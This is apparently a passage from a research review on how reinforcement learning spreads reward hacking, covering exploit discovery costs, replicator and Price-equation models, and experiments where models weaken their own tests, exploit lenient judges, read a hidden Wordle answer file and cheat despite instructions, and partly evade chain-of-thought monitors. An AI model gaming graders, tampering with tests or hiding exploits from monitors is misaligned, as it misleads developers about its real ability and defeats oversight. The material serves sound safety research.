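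Over 70 per cent of the exploits took 31 days or less to develop, and the median was 22 days. These times run from finding a vulnerability to having a working exploit. They leave out the search for the vulnerability, so they understate F. Busby bought only 4 per cent of the vulnerabilities from outsiders, so unlike most mass attackers, it seems to have done nearly all of the discovery work itself.

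The vulnerabilities remained secret for much longer than the exploits took to develop. Some were still secret when the study ended, so Ablon and Bogart used a method from medical research that estimates survival times when some patients are still alive. They estimated that the vulnerabilities stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years, more than a hundred times the median development time. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and a quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years.

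The average comes from an exponential curve, which assumes that a vulnerability has the same chance of becoming public in every period. The formula with p makes the same assumption. As a rough check, an average of 6.9 years would then mean that a quarter of the vulnerabilities become public within 2.0 years and a quarter survive for at least 9.6 years. The actual figures were 1.5 and 9.5 years, so the assumption fits long lifetimes well but somewhat underestimates early losses.

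In a typical 90-day period, others found and made public 0.87 per cent of the same vulnerabilities. The figure was 5.7 per cent for a year and 40 per cent for the whole 14 years. The chance that someone else will end an exploit's usefulness therefore depends heavily on how long its owner plans to keep using it.

These lifetimes may not be typical. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* describes the RAND dataset as small and potentially idiosyncratic, and notes that it shows how often vulnerabilities became public, not how often rivals found them in secret. The lack of data on secret discovery matters less for estimating how many times an exploit can be reused, because a rival who finds a vulnerability and says nothing doesn't stop the exploit from working.

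An exploit can also stay usable for years without being used often. Over 6.9 years, an exploit used once a week has about 360 uses, while one used once a year has about seven. The RAND figures measure how long exploits could be reused but not how often they were, and Ablon and Bogart list the cost of developing an exploit among the questions that need more research. The Symantec records show repeated use but don't measure cost directly. Neither study has an equivalent of h, since the attackers weren't choosing between an exploit and honest work on the same task. Together the studies support the assumptions that discovery is a large one-time cost and that a known exploit stays useful for a long time, but they can't establish the break-even count for an AI system in training.

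### Falling discovery costs

Sources from 2026 report that AI is making flaws much cheaper to find. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack*, a security company's account of its own tests, describes a flaw that was out of reach for publicly available models in May but cost $43 to find in July and about $4 in September. Exploits for known flaws have also become cheaper to develop. In tests described in Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), a model developed them in hours instead of weeks, at roughly $2,000 per exploit in one set of trials. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) cautions that finding a flaw is only part of the work, so a complete, dependable attack still costs more than running a model.

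If F in the worked example falls from 1,000 to 100 and nothing else changes, cheating becomes cheaper at the 12th use instead of the 112th. It also stays cheaper when patches come ten times as often, up to p = 0.09. But defenders can use the same tools and may find and patch exploits sooner. Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that monthly public disclosures of vulnerabilities doubled in 2026. The increase gives defenders more to fix but also leaves fewer flaws secret.

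Better models also lower the cost of honest work. The break-even count depends on the ratio of F to h − e, so if all three costs fall tenfold, the count does not change. Progress in AI favours cheating only if it reduces the cost of finding exploits faster than it reduces the saving from using them.

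## Mathematical models of how reinforcement learning spreads an exploit

The break-even count shows when an exploit has saved as much effort as it took to find, but reinforcement learning only compares rewards and never calculates this count. Whether an exploit spreads depends on how often attempts find it, how much more reward it earns than other behaviour, and how much an update in one environment changes behaviour in others.

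### How effort affects the reward

A pass-or-fail reward does not depend on effort, so it does not directly favor the three-step postage exploit over the thirty-step fix. A length penalty of 0.001 per step would favor the exploit, which would earn 0.997 while the honest fix would earn 0.970.

A longer solution is less likely to fit within the limit on an attempt's length, and it has more steps that can go wrong. Suppose the model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and a single mistake ruins the attempt. A three-step exploit then succeeds in 97 per cent of attempts, and a 30-step honest fix succeeds in 74 per cent. If the model gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time, the exploit succeeds in 99.7 per cent of attempts and the honest fix in 97.0 per cent, so most of the exploit's advantage disappears as the model becomes more reliable.

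Failed searches also affect training, usually in favour of honest work. An attempt that uses all its steps searching for an exploit and finds none gets a reward of 0. If other attempts in its group corrected the price and got 1, the update makes searching less probable. Training therefore discourages long searches on tasks the model can already do. If every attempt in the group fails, the rewards are equal, so the update doesn't discourage searching.

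### The chance of finding a rare exploit

Let ε be the probability that one attempt hits on a working exploit by chance, without a deliberate search. The probability that n independent attempts all miss it is (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one finds it is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

Suppose ε is 1 in 100,000. A run of 500 updates, each using 32 tasks with 16 attempts per task, makes 256,000 attempts. The chance that all of them miss the exploit is about 8 per cent, so training has about a 92 per cent chance of finding it.

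Large developers make many more attempts than this. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a training run with over 100 million attempts in four weeks.

| Chance per attempt (ε) | Chance of discovery in 256,000 attempts | Chance of discovery in 100 million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 92% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 23% | almost 100% |
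| 1 in 10 million | 2.5% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.26% | 63% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.03% | 10% |

The last column overstates the probability of discovering a narrow exploit, because n should count only attempts in environments where the exploit works. If a run divides 256,000 attempts evenly among 1,000 environments, only 256 attempts could discover an exploit that works in just one environment. The probability of discovery is then 0.26 per cent, compared with 92 per cent for an exploit that works in all 1,000.

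The formula also assumes that ε is constant. If training on honest successes makes odd behaviour rarer, so that ε halves every 100 updates, the 92 per cent falls to about 51 per cent. Seeding raises ε instead. At an ε of 1 in 1,000, the first discovery would take about two updates on average.

The same condition applies to desirable behaviour. Reflection wanted to train Beam to decline questions it couldn't answer, but the starting model rarely declined anything, so reinforcement learning had almost nothing to reward. Before reinforcement learning, the company therefore trained the model on worked examples, about two thirds of which were refusals to guess. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the general point that exploration determines which strategies the reward can evaluate.

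A single discovery may not change much, but in the example above the expected number of discoveries is 2.56, and the chance of at least two is 72 per cent. GRPO, a widely used training method, compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group, so the effect of a discovery depends on how the other attempts do. If the exploit is the only success among 16 attempts, the average is 1/16 and the exploit's reward is 15/16 above it. If 14 honest attempts also succeed, the exploit's reward is only 1/16 above the average. A discovery on a hard task can therefore get fifteen times as much reinforcement as one on an easy task.

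### How a discovered exploit becomes common

A model seldom writes exactly the same attempt twice, so an exploit can spread only if reinforcing one attempt makes similar ones more probable. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, give a formula for this. Let Uᵢ be the direction in which the weights would have to move to make attempt i more probable. If an update reinforces attempt j with strength Aⱼ, then approximately

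Δ log π(i) = ηAⱼ(Uᵢ · Uⱼ),

where η is the learning rate and π(i) is the probability of attempt i. If the two directions are similar, reinforcing one attempt also reinforces the other. Huang and colleagues define a strategy as a group of attempts that respond to updates in nearly the same way. On a set of mathematics problems, these groups corresponded to recognisably different methods of solution.

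An exploit can be treated as one such strategy. Let x be its share of attempts, s the average reward of attempts that use it, and b the average reward of the rest. The *replicator equation*, which comes from evolutionary biology, makes a strategy grow in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the overall average:

dx/dt = ηx(s − [xs + (1 − x)b]) = ηx(1 − x)(s − b).

Here t counts updates and η sets the speed of learning. While s and b stay constant, each update multiplies the odds of using the exploit, x/(1 − x), by the same factor.

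Suppose the exploit always works, other attempts at the postage task succeed 60 per cent of the time, and η is 0.1. The odds then grow by about 4 per cent per update.

| Updates | Attempts that use the exploit | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% | 0.600 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 0.600 |
| 200 | 2.9% | 0.612 |
| 250 | 18% | 0.672 |
| 300 | 62% | 0.848 |
| 400 | 98.9% | 0.996 |

The exploit appears in half of all attempts after about 288 updates. A developer who watched only the average reward would see almost no change for the first 200 updates, and then what looks like a sudden improvement in skill.

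Honest work can still remain more common than the exploit if it improves quickly enough. Suppose practice closes the gap between s and b by about 1 per cent per update, so that the gap halves every 69 updates. The exploit's odds then grow about 55-fold in total before levelling off, and the exploit ends up in 0.05 per cent of attempts. In this example, it ends up in more than half of attempts only if the gap takes more than about 200 updates to halve.

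The replicator equation is too generous to rare strategies. At ε = 1 in 100,000, a batch of 512 attempts contains the exploit about once in every 195 updates, and a batch without it can't reinforce it directly. A simple alternative is a policy that stores one number per strategy and converts the numbers into probabilities. Under ordinary gradient training, the average push on each number is the strategy's probability multiplied by its advantage, which is its reward minus the average. With two strategies, this gives

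dx/dt = 2ηx²(1 − x)²(s − b).

Halving the exploit's starting share delays its spread by only 17 updates under the replicator equation, but roughly doubles the wait under this one. Real networks may not follow either equation. For example, reinforcing an honest attempt that reads the test files might also make the network more likely to interfere with the tests, even before it has done so in any attempt.

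Huang and colleagues also proved that GRPO and two related methods tend to concentrate nearly all the probability for a given question on one strategy. The theorem assumes large sets of questions, updates that are small relative to the length of an attempt, and accuracy that stays above zero and below 100 per cent. It doesn't determine whether that strategy will be honest.

The theorem applies to each question separately, so a model can end up using different strategies for different questions. *Select and Improve* (2026) observed this in experiments, where reinforcement learning taught the model which strategy from its earlier training data to use on which problems. A model could therefore learn to fix simple postage programs honestly and to tamper with the tests on hard ones.

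### How the starting model affects the outcome

The same rule, probability times advantage, shows why the starting model matters. Suppose interfering with the postage tests always earns 1, trying to fix the program earns 0.8 on average, and everything else earns 0. The model begins with 2 per cent exploits, 8 per cent honest attempts and 90 per cent useless ones, so the average reward is 0.084. The push on the honest strategy is then 0.08 × 0.716, or about 0.057, compared with 0.02 × 0.916, or about 0.018, for the exploit.

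Honest work is reinforced three times as strongly as the exploit, even though it earns less reward, because the model tries it four times as often. If each strategy had started at 5 per cent, the exploit would have been reinforced more strongly.

The honest strategy's lead is temporary in this model. Once nearly every attempt is honest, the average reward is close to 0.8, so honest attempts earn almost no more than average, while an occasional exploit still earns 0.2 more. The exploit's share grows very slowly at first because the model rarely tries it. With exact gradients and unlimited training, the exploit always becomes dominant, and the starting model affects only how long that takes. A real run learns from limited samples and eventually stops, so two copies of the same starting model can finish with different strategies because one happened to try the exploit early.

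If honest work also earns a reward of 1, the more common strategy becomes still more common. In the equations, the logarithm of the ratio of the two strategies' probabilities changes at a rate proportional to the difference between those probabilities. A small lead at the start of training can therefore become large even though the rewards are equal.

Different motives are especially likely to earn equal reward. A model may correct the price because the customer asked, or because it expects tests to check the price, and earn the same reward either way. The model's starting mix of motives influences which one training strengthens, and the two could lead to different behaviour once an exploit is available. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, argues that developers should separate training that changes actions from training that changes motives, and be humble about how well anyone can predict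 changes in motives.

A common safeguard gives the starting model more lasting influence. Developers subtract a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the starting policy. With the usual form of this penalty, called KL divergence, the best available policy gives each strategy a share proportional to

(starting share) × exp(reward/β).

An exploit that starts in 1 of 100,000 attempts and earns 0.4 more reward than honest work would come to make up more than half of attempts if the penalty strength β were below 0.4/ln(100,000), or about 0.035. A stronger penalty would keep the exploit in the minority but also limit useful learning. Huang and colleagues proved that, for any fixed penalty of this kind, a large enough difference in reward still concentrates the policy on one strategy.

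### Habits that spread alongside success

Reinforcement learning can also spread habits that the grader doesn't reward, if they tend to accompany success. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, another result from evolutionary biology. Give each attempt a score z for how strongly it shows some trait, and let T be the policy's average score. Let ω be an attempt's probability after an update divided by its probability before. Then

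ΔT = Cov(ω, z) + E[ωΔz].

The first term, *selection*, is the covariance between z and ω. It is positive when the update favours attempts that show more of the trait. The second term, *transmission*, covers changes in the score of the same attempt, which can happen if researchers measure the trait inside the network. It is zero for a trait that is visible in the output, such as flattery, because the same answer gets the same score whichever version of the model writes it.

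If the trait is the use of an exploit, z is 1 or 0 and the selection term becomes x(1 − x)(ω₁ − ω₀), where ω₁ and ω₀ are the average values of ω with and without the exploit. When ω₁ − ω₀ is proportional to the difference in reward, this is again the replicator equation.

The Price equation also applies to traits that are not rewarded directly. Suppose a tenth of attempts at the postage task begin by reading the tests, and these attempts pass more often because the tests reveal what the program should do. If an update makes such attempts 20 per cent more probable on average, their share rises from 10 to 12 per cent. A model that reads the tests more often may also be more likely to find a way to interfere with them, so reinforcing an honest habit could raise ε.

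Soubki and colleagues first tested the equation on an artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. They rewarded only the quality of an action and gave some actions an irrelevant trait. The trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was negative. If no action had the trait, it couldn't spread, whatever its relationship with quality.

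They then trained a language model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer from a user, which was right between 10 and 90 per cent of the time depending on the run. The grader rewarded only correct answers, regardless of whether the model agreed with the user. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate set of questions. A suggestion that is right half the time is more accurate than a guess among four options, so following suggestions earned more reward in training than guessing.

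The Price equation closely matched the growth of this habit, but it is true by definition for any update, so the match mainly shows that the researchers could estimate its terms from samples. Calculating ω also requires the updated model, so researchers can use the equation to identify which traits an update favoured, but they can't use it to predict the next update without a separate theory of how ω depends on reward.

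### Strategies that work in many environments

Reward-seeking could spread through many environments at once. A model can try to predict what the grader will reward in any environment, while knowledge of the postage tests may help only with the postage task. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 blog post, models the competition between these two kinds of strategy.

The post builds on the *behavioral selection model*, in which a pattern of thought gains influence over a model's actions if it leads to behaviour that training reinforces. Which pattern ends up with the most influence depends on this selection and on how likely each pattern was to begin with. Training doesn't have to produce reward-seeking, since a model could in principle memorise a good action for every situation without ever reasoning about reward.

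For each environment i, let xᵢ be the share of attempts in which the model reasons about reward. Its average reward in those attempts is sᵢ, the reward-seeking skill, and its average in the others is bᵢ, the local skill. Its expected reward is then

Rᵢ = xᵢsᵢ + (1 − xᵢ)bᵢ.

In the replicator example, s stayed fixed. Here, both skills can improve with practice, and each improves faster the more often the model uses it. The speed also depends on the skill's *learnability*. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a similar effect. Reflection made the reasoning more concise in the worked examples that Beam had imitated. Beam's conversation started at the same quality as before, but it improved much faster under the same reinforcement learning.

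*Coupling* determines how much an update in one environment affects the others. Both the habit of thinking about reward and the skills can transfer. Beam also showed unwanted transfer. After training on tasks that required it to ask a simulated user for missing information, it began to ask unnecessary questions in ordinary conversation, and Reflection had to add penalties to stop it.

In a single environment, a rare reward-seeking strategy can win if it earns more reward from the start and local skill doesn't catch up too quickly. It can also win if it starts no better but improves fast enough to pull ahead before local skill reaches its limit.

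Adding environments favors reward-seeking if its lessons transfer better than local skills do. Suppose there are M identical environments, and each update in one affects reward-seeking in every other k times as much as in its own. The total effect on reward-seeking is then 1 + (M − 1)k times as large as in a single environment. Local skills get no such boost if they don't transfer. The *critical diversity* is the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking becomes dominant.

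The earlier replicator example illustrates this if a general strategy replaces the exploit. In one environment, the strategy's odds grew 55-fold before local skill caught up, which was too little to make a strategy that started at 1 in 100,000 dominant. If k = 0.1 and every environment gets the same training, the strategy becomes dominant at 20 environments. If it started at 1 in 100 million, it would need 38 environments.

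*Physics of RL* found a different relationship in its simulations, where each tenfold drop in a strategy's starting probability multiplied the critical diversity, or number of environments needed, by roughly the same factor. The second growth equation gives the same pattern, because a strategy gets less reinforcement when the model tries it less often. Whether a very rare strategy needs twice as many environments or a thousand times as many therefore depends on how real training reinforces rare behaviour.

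The post also simulated up to 10,000 varied environments, with more transfer between similar ones. As the starting probability fell, critical diversity rose in much the same way whether the environments varied along four dimensions or a hundred. The simulations rescaled the distances between environments to make the results comparable, so their absolute numbers have little meaning.

The post describes several of its own assumptions as strong and unrealistic:

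- Every attempt either involves reward-seeking or doesn't, with nothing in between.
- The effects of different environments simply add up.
- Both strategies can eventually reach a perfect score.
- Getting better at the task in the ordinary way doesn't help a model that reasons about reward.

The last assumption disadvantages reward-seeking, because a model that has learned to write good code can presumably still write it while thinking about the grader. The main results also require reward-seeking to earn more reward on average at the start and to transfer at least as well as local skill. If either condition fails, adding environments may not help reward-seeking.

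A commenter objected that the model has no cost term. The commenter argued that if reward-seeking transfers very well, it should win however rare it is at first, because learning a separate skill for every environment is inefficient. But if reward-seeking only adds a layer of thought on top of local skill, training should drop that layer and improve the local skill instead. The commenter also pointed out that general usefulness doesn't define reward-seeking, since arithmetic is useful in many environments too.

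Learnability captures part of the initial effort of learning a strategy, because a skill that takes more practice grows more slowly. The model leaves out the effort of using it, and the post explicitly sets aside penalties for long reasoning. This matters most late in training, once both strategies earn a perfect score, because neither then has an advantage and their shares stop changing. Even a small length penalty would then start to remove reward-seeking that only adds words to honest work, but it would favour reward-seeking that leads to short exploits as long as e stays below h.

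### Varied training with a fixed amount of computation

In *Physics of RL*, training continues until skills stop improving, so adding environments also adds computation. Developers usually have a fixed amount of computation to divide among environments. *Trait Selection Decomposition*, by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, addresses this case with a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for the same computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

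Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces the framework and reports that it held up in tests on several training pipelines and models. The framework is meant to explain why traits spread by using measurements rather than qualitative arguments, so that developers can change the pressure that produces a harmful trait instead of only suppressing the trait afterwards.

The discovery formula is one reason to expect the prediction to hold. When developers divide a fixed number of attempts among more environments, the model has fewer chances to find each local exploit but as many as before to find a general one. Varied training therefore protects somewhat against local exploits but very little against general ones.

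The effect on growth is less certain. Suppose the replicator example runs for 500 updates, but developers divide each batch evenly among M environments. Local skill in each environment then improves more slowly, which leaves the general strategy's advantage in place for longer. The logarithm of its odds rises by

4[1 + (M − 1)k](1 − e^(−5/M)).

With one environment, a strategy that starts at 0.001 per cent of attempts ends at about 0.05 per cent. With 20 environments and complete transfer (k = 1), it ends above 99 per cent. With 20 environments and k = 0.1, it ends at 0.01 per cent, which is lower than with one environment. With these numbers, dividing the budget among 20 environments makes the strategy more common only if k is above about 0.18. The prediction therefore depends on how well the strategy transfers, even if it is useful in every environment.

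### Measuring the quantities in the models

The equations can produce almost any outcome if their parameters are unconstrained, so they are useful only if researchers measure those parameters. *Physics of RL* argues that analysing existing large training runs would be hopelessly difficult, because nobody could study each assumption separately. It proposes experiments on small language models in which researchers set the starting frequency of reward-seeking and its initial advantage. They would train on one environment at a time, measure what changes in the others, and check whether the equations predict what happens when they train on several together.

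| Quantity | How researchers could measure it |
|---|---|
| Starting frequency (ε or x) | Sample many attempts before training and count those that use the strategy |
| Difference in reward (s − b) | Compare attempts with and without the strategy throughout training |
| Learnability | Record how fast each kind of attempt improves with the same amount of practice |
| Coupling (k) | Train in one environment and measure the change in others |
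| Running cost (e) and honest cost (h) | Count the steps or words in successful attempts of each kind |

The exploits that amortization makes important are rare at the start, so their starting frequency is hard to measure. Researchers would need about 300,000 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a 1 in 100,000 exploit even once, which is more attempts than the whole 500-update run in the discovery example. They could instead give the model a higher starting frequency, as the post suggests, but they would then have to extrapolate to rarer strategies, where the two growth equations differ most.

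Reward-seeking is also hard to detect from actions alone, since a reward-seeker and an honest model may behave identically in training. Apollo Research and OpenAI measured its growth in one model, but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) found no such effect in the open model Olmo 3. The toy models allow for both results, because Olmo 3 and the other model may have differed in starting frequency, transfer or the variety of their training.

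## Experiments within a single environment

An exploit keeps working as long as its environment stays the same, so a fixed environment is the easiest place to measure the discovery cost (F), the running cost (e) and the honest cost (h). Early experiments used video games, and programs trained on them sometimes came to rely on an *environment quirk*, an accidental feature such as a bug or a fixed starting state. In more recent experiments, researchers plant an exploit in a language model's training tasks and record how long it takes to spread.

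### Environment quirks in Atari games

The Arcade Learning Environment lets researchers train programs on games for the Atari 2600 console. In its original version, every episode began in the same state, and in almost all games a given sequence of joystick moves always led to the same result. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) describes the Brute, a program designed to exploit this. The Brute records the sequences it has tried, replays the best one, and occasionally makes a random move in case it leads to a higher score. In an earlier test, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

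The researchers introduced *sticky actions* to stop programs from relying on memorized sequences. At every moment of play, the game has a 25 per cent chance of repeating the previous move instead of carrying out the new one. A memorized sequence soon no longer matches the game, while a program that responds to the screen can correct itself. The table compares the average scores of the Brute and DQN, a standard method that learns to choose moves from the screen image, over the last 100 episodes of training.

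| Game | Brute, original | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, original | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

With sticky actions, the Brute lost 62 to 100 per cent of its score, while DQN never lost more than 11 per cent. A memorized sequence could hardly ever be reused, but playing properly was barely harder than before. Even without sticky actions, DQN beat the Brute in three of the five games, because 50 million frames were not enough for the Brute to find a good sequence. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for this kind of research, turned sticky actions on by default.

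A weaker remedy is to begin each episode with a random number of idle moves. The rest of the game stays predictable, so methods like the Brute still do well, and a program can still trigger a bug with perfectly timed moves. Q\*bert, in which the player hops around a pyramid of platforms, has such a bug.

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (*Back to Basics*, 2018) found the exploit while testing evolution strategies, which make many randomly altered copies of a network, play the game with each, and combine the best into the next version. One of their networks finished the first level and then jumped around, seemingly at random. The platforms blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million, but the game didn't move on to the second level. The researchers couldn't explain why.

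Three networks, each trained on Q\*bert for five hours on the equivalent of 800 processors, averaged 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137 points. After one hour the best average had been 8,000, so none of them was using the bug by then. In 22 of 30 test games, which differed only in their starting conditions, the highest-scoring network failed to trigger the bug and scored low. Its average was still about 16 times that of the next best network. An exploit that usually fails can therefore beat reliable play if the score has no upper limit. A pass-or-fail reward removes that advantage.

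Another Q\*bert network learned to jump off the platforms with an enemy close behind. The enemy followed and died, which earned enough points to replace the lost life, and the network reused this exploit over and over within a single episode.

### Planted exploits in small language models

In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), researchers at the AI company Prime Intellect planted a deliberately arbitrary exploit. They trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model to write short texts that followed rules, such as using exactly five sentences and no commas. The reward combined a visible score for following the rules with a hidden score for including a particular word, such as "silver", which the prompt did not mention. Each run lasted 100 updates with 128 attempts per update, took half an hour and cost $0.64.

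In the first experiment, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest, without the other rules, and each run rewarded a different word.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories containing it before training | Updates until half of stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at update 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
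| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Above a starting share of about 1 per cent, each doubling of the share saved three to five updates. The replicator equation predicts a fixed saving per doubling. "Tuesday" started half as common as "copper" and took more than twice as long, which is closer to the alternative equation's prediction that halving the share roughly doubles the wait. At its starting rate, "Tuesday" would appear in only about one batch in five.

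The results for the rarest words are weak evidence for either equation. All six percentages are multiples of 1/640, which suggests that the researchers counted words in 640 stories and found "Tuesday" once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times. The words also differed in how easily they fit the task. Copper keys and copper-coloured leaves belong in a forest story, so rewarding "copper" changed little else. "Tuesday" had, in effect, a higher running cost, because the model had to write a different sort of story to include it, and "iron" became more common by 20 percentage points.

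Prime Intellect then kept the word fixed and changed how the visible score worked. When the model had to satisfy every rule to get any credit, it almost never did, and the hidden word appeared in half of attempts after 38 updates. When only the easiest rule counted, the model passed it from the start, and the word took 47 updates to become that common. It took the longest when seven rules each earned partial credit and the model could keep improving, at 77 updates. When every attempt gets the same visible score, the hidden word is the only difference training can reinforce.

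Some attempts to discourage the word backfired. A rule against using the letter "v", which "silver" breaks, made the visible score harder to improve, and the word spread further. An instruction not to write about metals made the word take over earlier, at update 41 instead of 64, and at update 53 instead of 66 in a model with three billion parameters. The researchers suggest that mentioning metals made related words more likely, and that small models handle "do not" poorly. Differences of ten or twenty updates could also be partly due to chance.

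These experiments measure how fast a bonus spreads when earning it takes almost no extra effort. The model could include the word and still follow the rules, so the exploit didn't replace the honest work as interfering with the postage tests does.

### Predicting which exploit spreads first

Developers sometimes use a language model as a judge, which compares an answer with a reference solution and decides whether it is correct. Some judges accept answers with no content, such as a single punctuation mark. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether they could predict which of these flaws a model would exploit. They multiplied three numbers to get a flaw's *exposure*:

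exposure = N × p × a,

where N is here the number of attempts per update, p is how often the untrained model produces the empty answer, and a is how often the judge accepts it. With 256 attempts, a p of 2 per cent and an a of 60 per cent, training would reward the exploit about three times per update.

The model almost never produced such answers by itself. Only 19 of 174,760 responses matched any of the 14 types in the study. Lyu and colleagues therefore seeded the exploit before reinforcement learning began, by mixing the empty answers into the model's worked examples in different proportions.

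An exploit took hold in 12 of the researchers' 36 main runs, and in all 12 the exploit with the highest exposure took hold first. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified the first exploit in six of those runs, and the model's starting frequency alone identified it in two. In four further runs, the researchers blocked one exploit, as a patch would. A different one took hold each time, and they correctly predicted which one in three of the four runs.

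Each exploit earned between 234 and 804 rewards before it took hold, so a single lucky discovery was far from enough. Without seeding, the combined exposure of all 14 types would have been below 0.03 even if the judge had accepted every empty answer. If that rate stayed constant, collecting 234 rewards would take about 8,400 updates, or more than two million attempts. The experiments lasted 300 updates, but the largest commercial runs make far more than two million attempts.

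No exploit spread on easy problems. On hard ones, an exploit was often the only success in its group, so each reward reinforced it about 2.6 times as strongly. This seems to conflict with the Prime Intellect result, where the hidden word also spread when the task was too easy, but the hidden word always earned an extra reward. Here, the judge gave an accepted empty answer the same reward as a correct one, so the exploit had little advantage on easy problems.

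In four runs, the researchers seeded a frequent exploit alongside a more reliable one. The frequent exploit spread first in all four, but the reliable one had replaced it by the end of three. A model that has already learned to cheat can therefore keep moving to exploits that work more often.

### Predicting when cheating takes over

Exposure worked well for comparing exploits under the same training settings, but predicting the onset of cheating under different settings is harder. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs on programming problems for *SimHack*. In most runs, the model could earn full reward by weakening the tests of its own code, and in the rest by fitting only the examples shown in the problem. The researchers defined onset as the first update at which at least half of attempts cheated.

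A model that cheated more before training sometimes reached onset later. Onset also depended on the order of the problems, the number of attempts per problem and the learning rate, and it varied between runs with identical settings. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise found large differences in onset between biases planted in a grader, and linked these differences to how closely each bias was entangled with the task.

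SimHack simulates training without a language model. For each problem, it stores the probabilities of a correct attempt, a cheating attempt and anything else. It draws a batch of simulated attempts, calculates which ones training would reinforce, and adjusts the probabilities for all the problems. A few real runs determine how large these adjustments should be, including how much cheating on one problem encourages cheating on others.

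Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and used it to predict eight sets of runs with a four-billion-parameter model. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3 per cent on average. When they instead used five real runs with the target settings to predict five others, the average error was 23.5 per cent. One of the eight sets had no error under either method, probably because cheating never reached half of attempts and the researchers recorded the last update as the onset. Without that set, the average errors are about 12.9 and 26.9 per cent. The simulator could do better than real runs because five runs are a small sample when luck has so much influence.

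The researchers also used the simulator to help choose the order of the training problems. Four orders chosen this way delayed onset by an average of 96.6 per cent compared with four simpler ones. When training stopped at onset, models trained with the chosen orders also solved slightly more problems honestly. Starting with easy problems, a common practice, led to earlier onset, possibly because it leaves the hard problems for later, when few honest successes are available to compete with cheating. Making more attempts per problem also led to earlier onset, as expected from the discovery formula.

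### Repeated cheating through memory

An agent that can remember earlier episodes can reuse an exploit without any training. In one experiment in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, three models played ten consecutive games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, and kept everything from earlier games in memory. A file elsewhere on the computer contained the answer. The models often needed several games to discover it, but once they had cheated, they almost always cheated again. At the start of a new game, Gemini 3.1 Pro considered whether the approach that had worked in the last one would work again.

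This is close to the pattern expected from amortization, in which one search is followed by repeated use that takes little effort. However, some of the repetition may reflect differences between models. Models more willing to cheat will be overrepresented among those that cheat once, and they would also be more likely to cheat later even if they remembered nothing. Two other models never cheated in this set-up.

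A known exploit also wasn't always easy to use. Reading the answer file reliably helped models win, but when researchers planted bugs in a game's code, some models found a bug and did not turn it into a win. Explicit instructions not to cheat reduced cheating in all five models tested but did not eliminate it.

### How much reasoning a known exploit needs

One way to estimate e is to measure how much of its reasoning a model needs to earn the reward. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* describes models trained on mathematics problems with a planted weakness. In one version, the correct answer appeared in the prompt, disguised as a problem number. In another, the grader accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer.

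The researchers then cut off each model's written reasoning at various points, forced it to answer immediately, and calculated the average reward. An honest model needed most of its reasoning to do well, while a cheating model could earn the reward after only a small part of it. When the researchers removed the disguised answer or replaced it with a wrong one, the cheating model failed, so it was relying on the exploit rather than its own calculation.

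The cheating models nevertheless kept writing long explanations, so e was close to h when measured in words, even though cheating required much less reasoning. Shorter answers earned no extra reward, so the models probably gained from a higher success rate and not from less work. In one coding experiment, however, the smallest model stopped writing out its reasoning altogether.

In another experiment, the researchers made the exploit take more work by replacing the disclosed answer with a calculation of one to three steps. As described earlier, this slowed the spread of cheating but did not prevent it. A second language model that monitored the written reasoning could catch the more complicated versions, because the cheating model had to write out the calculation, but it missed many cases of simple copying. In the earlier notation, a higher e came with a higher q, the chance of getting caught.

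Cutting off the reasoning can also be used to detect exploits. On one set of mathematics problems, this method scored close to 1, where 1 means finding every case without false alarms, while a much larger monitoring model levelled off near 0.7. On coding problems, the method scored about 0.6 and the monitoring model below 0.1. The researchers expect that models trained to evade this method would learn to delay any sign of the exploit until the end of their reasoning.

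### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

Thaman tested finished models without training them further. The tasks involve processing data, searching service logs, speeding up programs and rebuilding damaged datasets. A model may face a single step or a chain of up to seven, in which later steps depend on earlier results. It has 15 minutes to run commands and edit files, and its instructions don't mention evaluation or monitoring.

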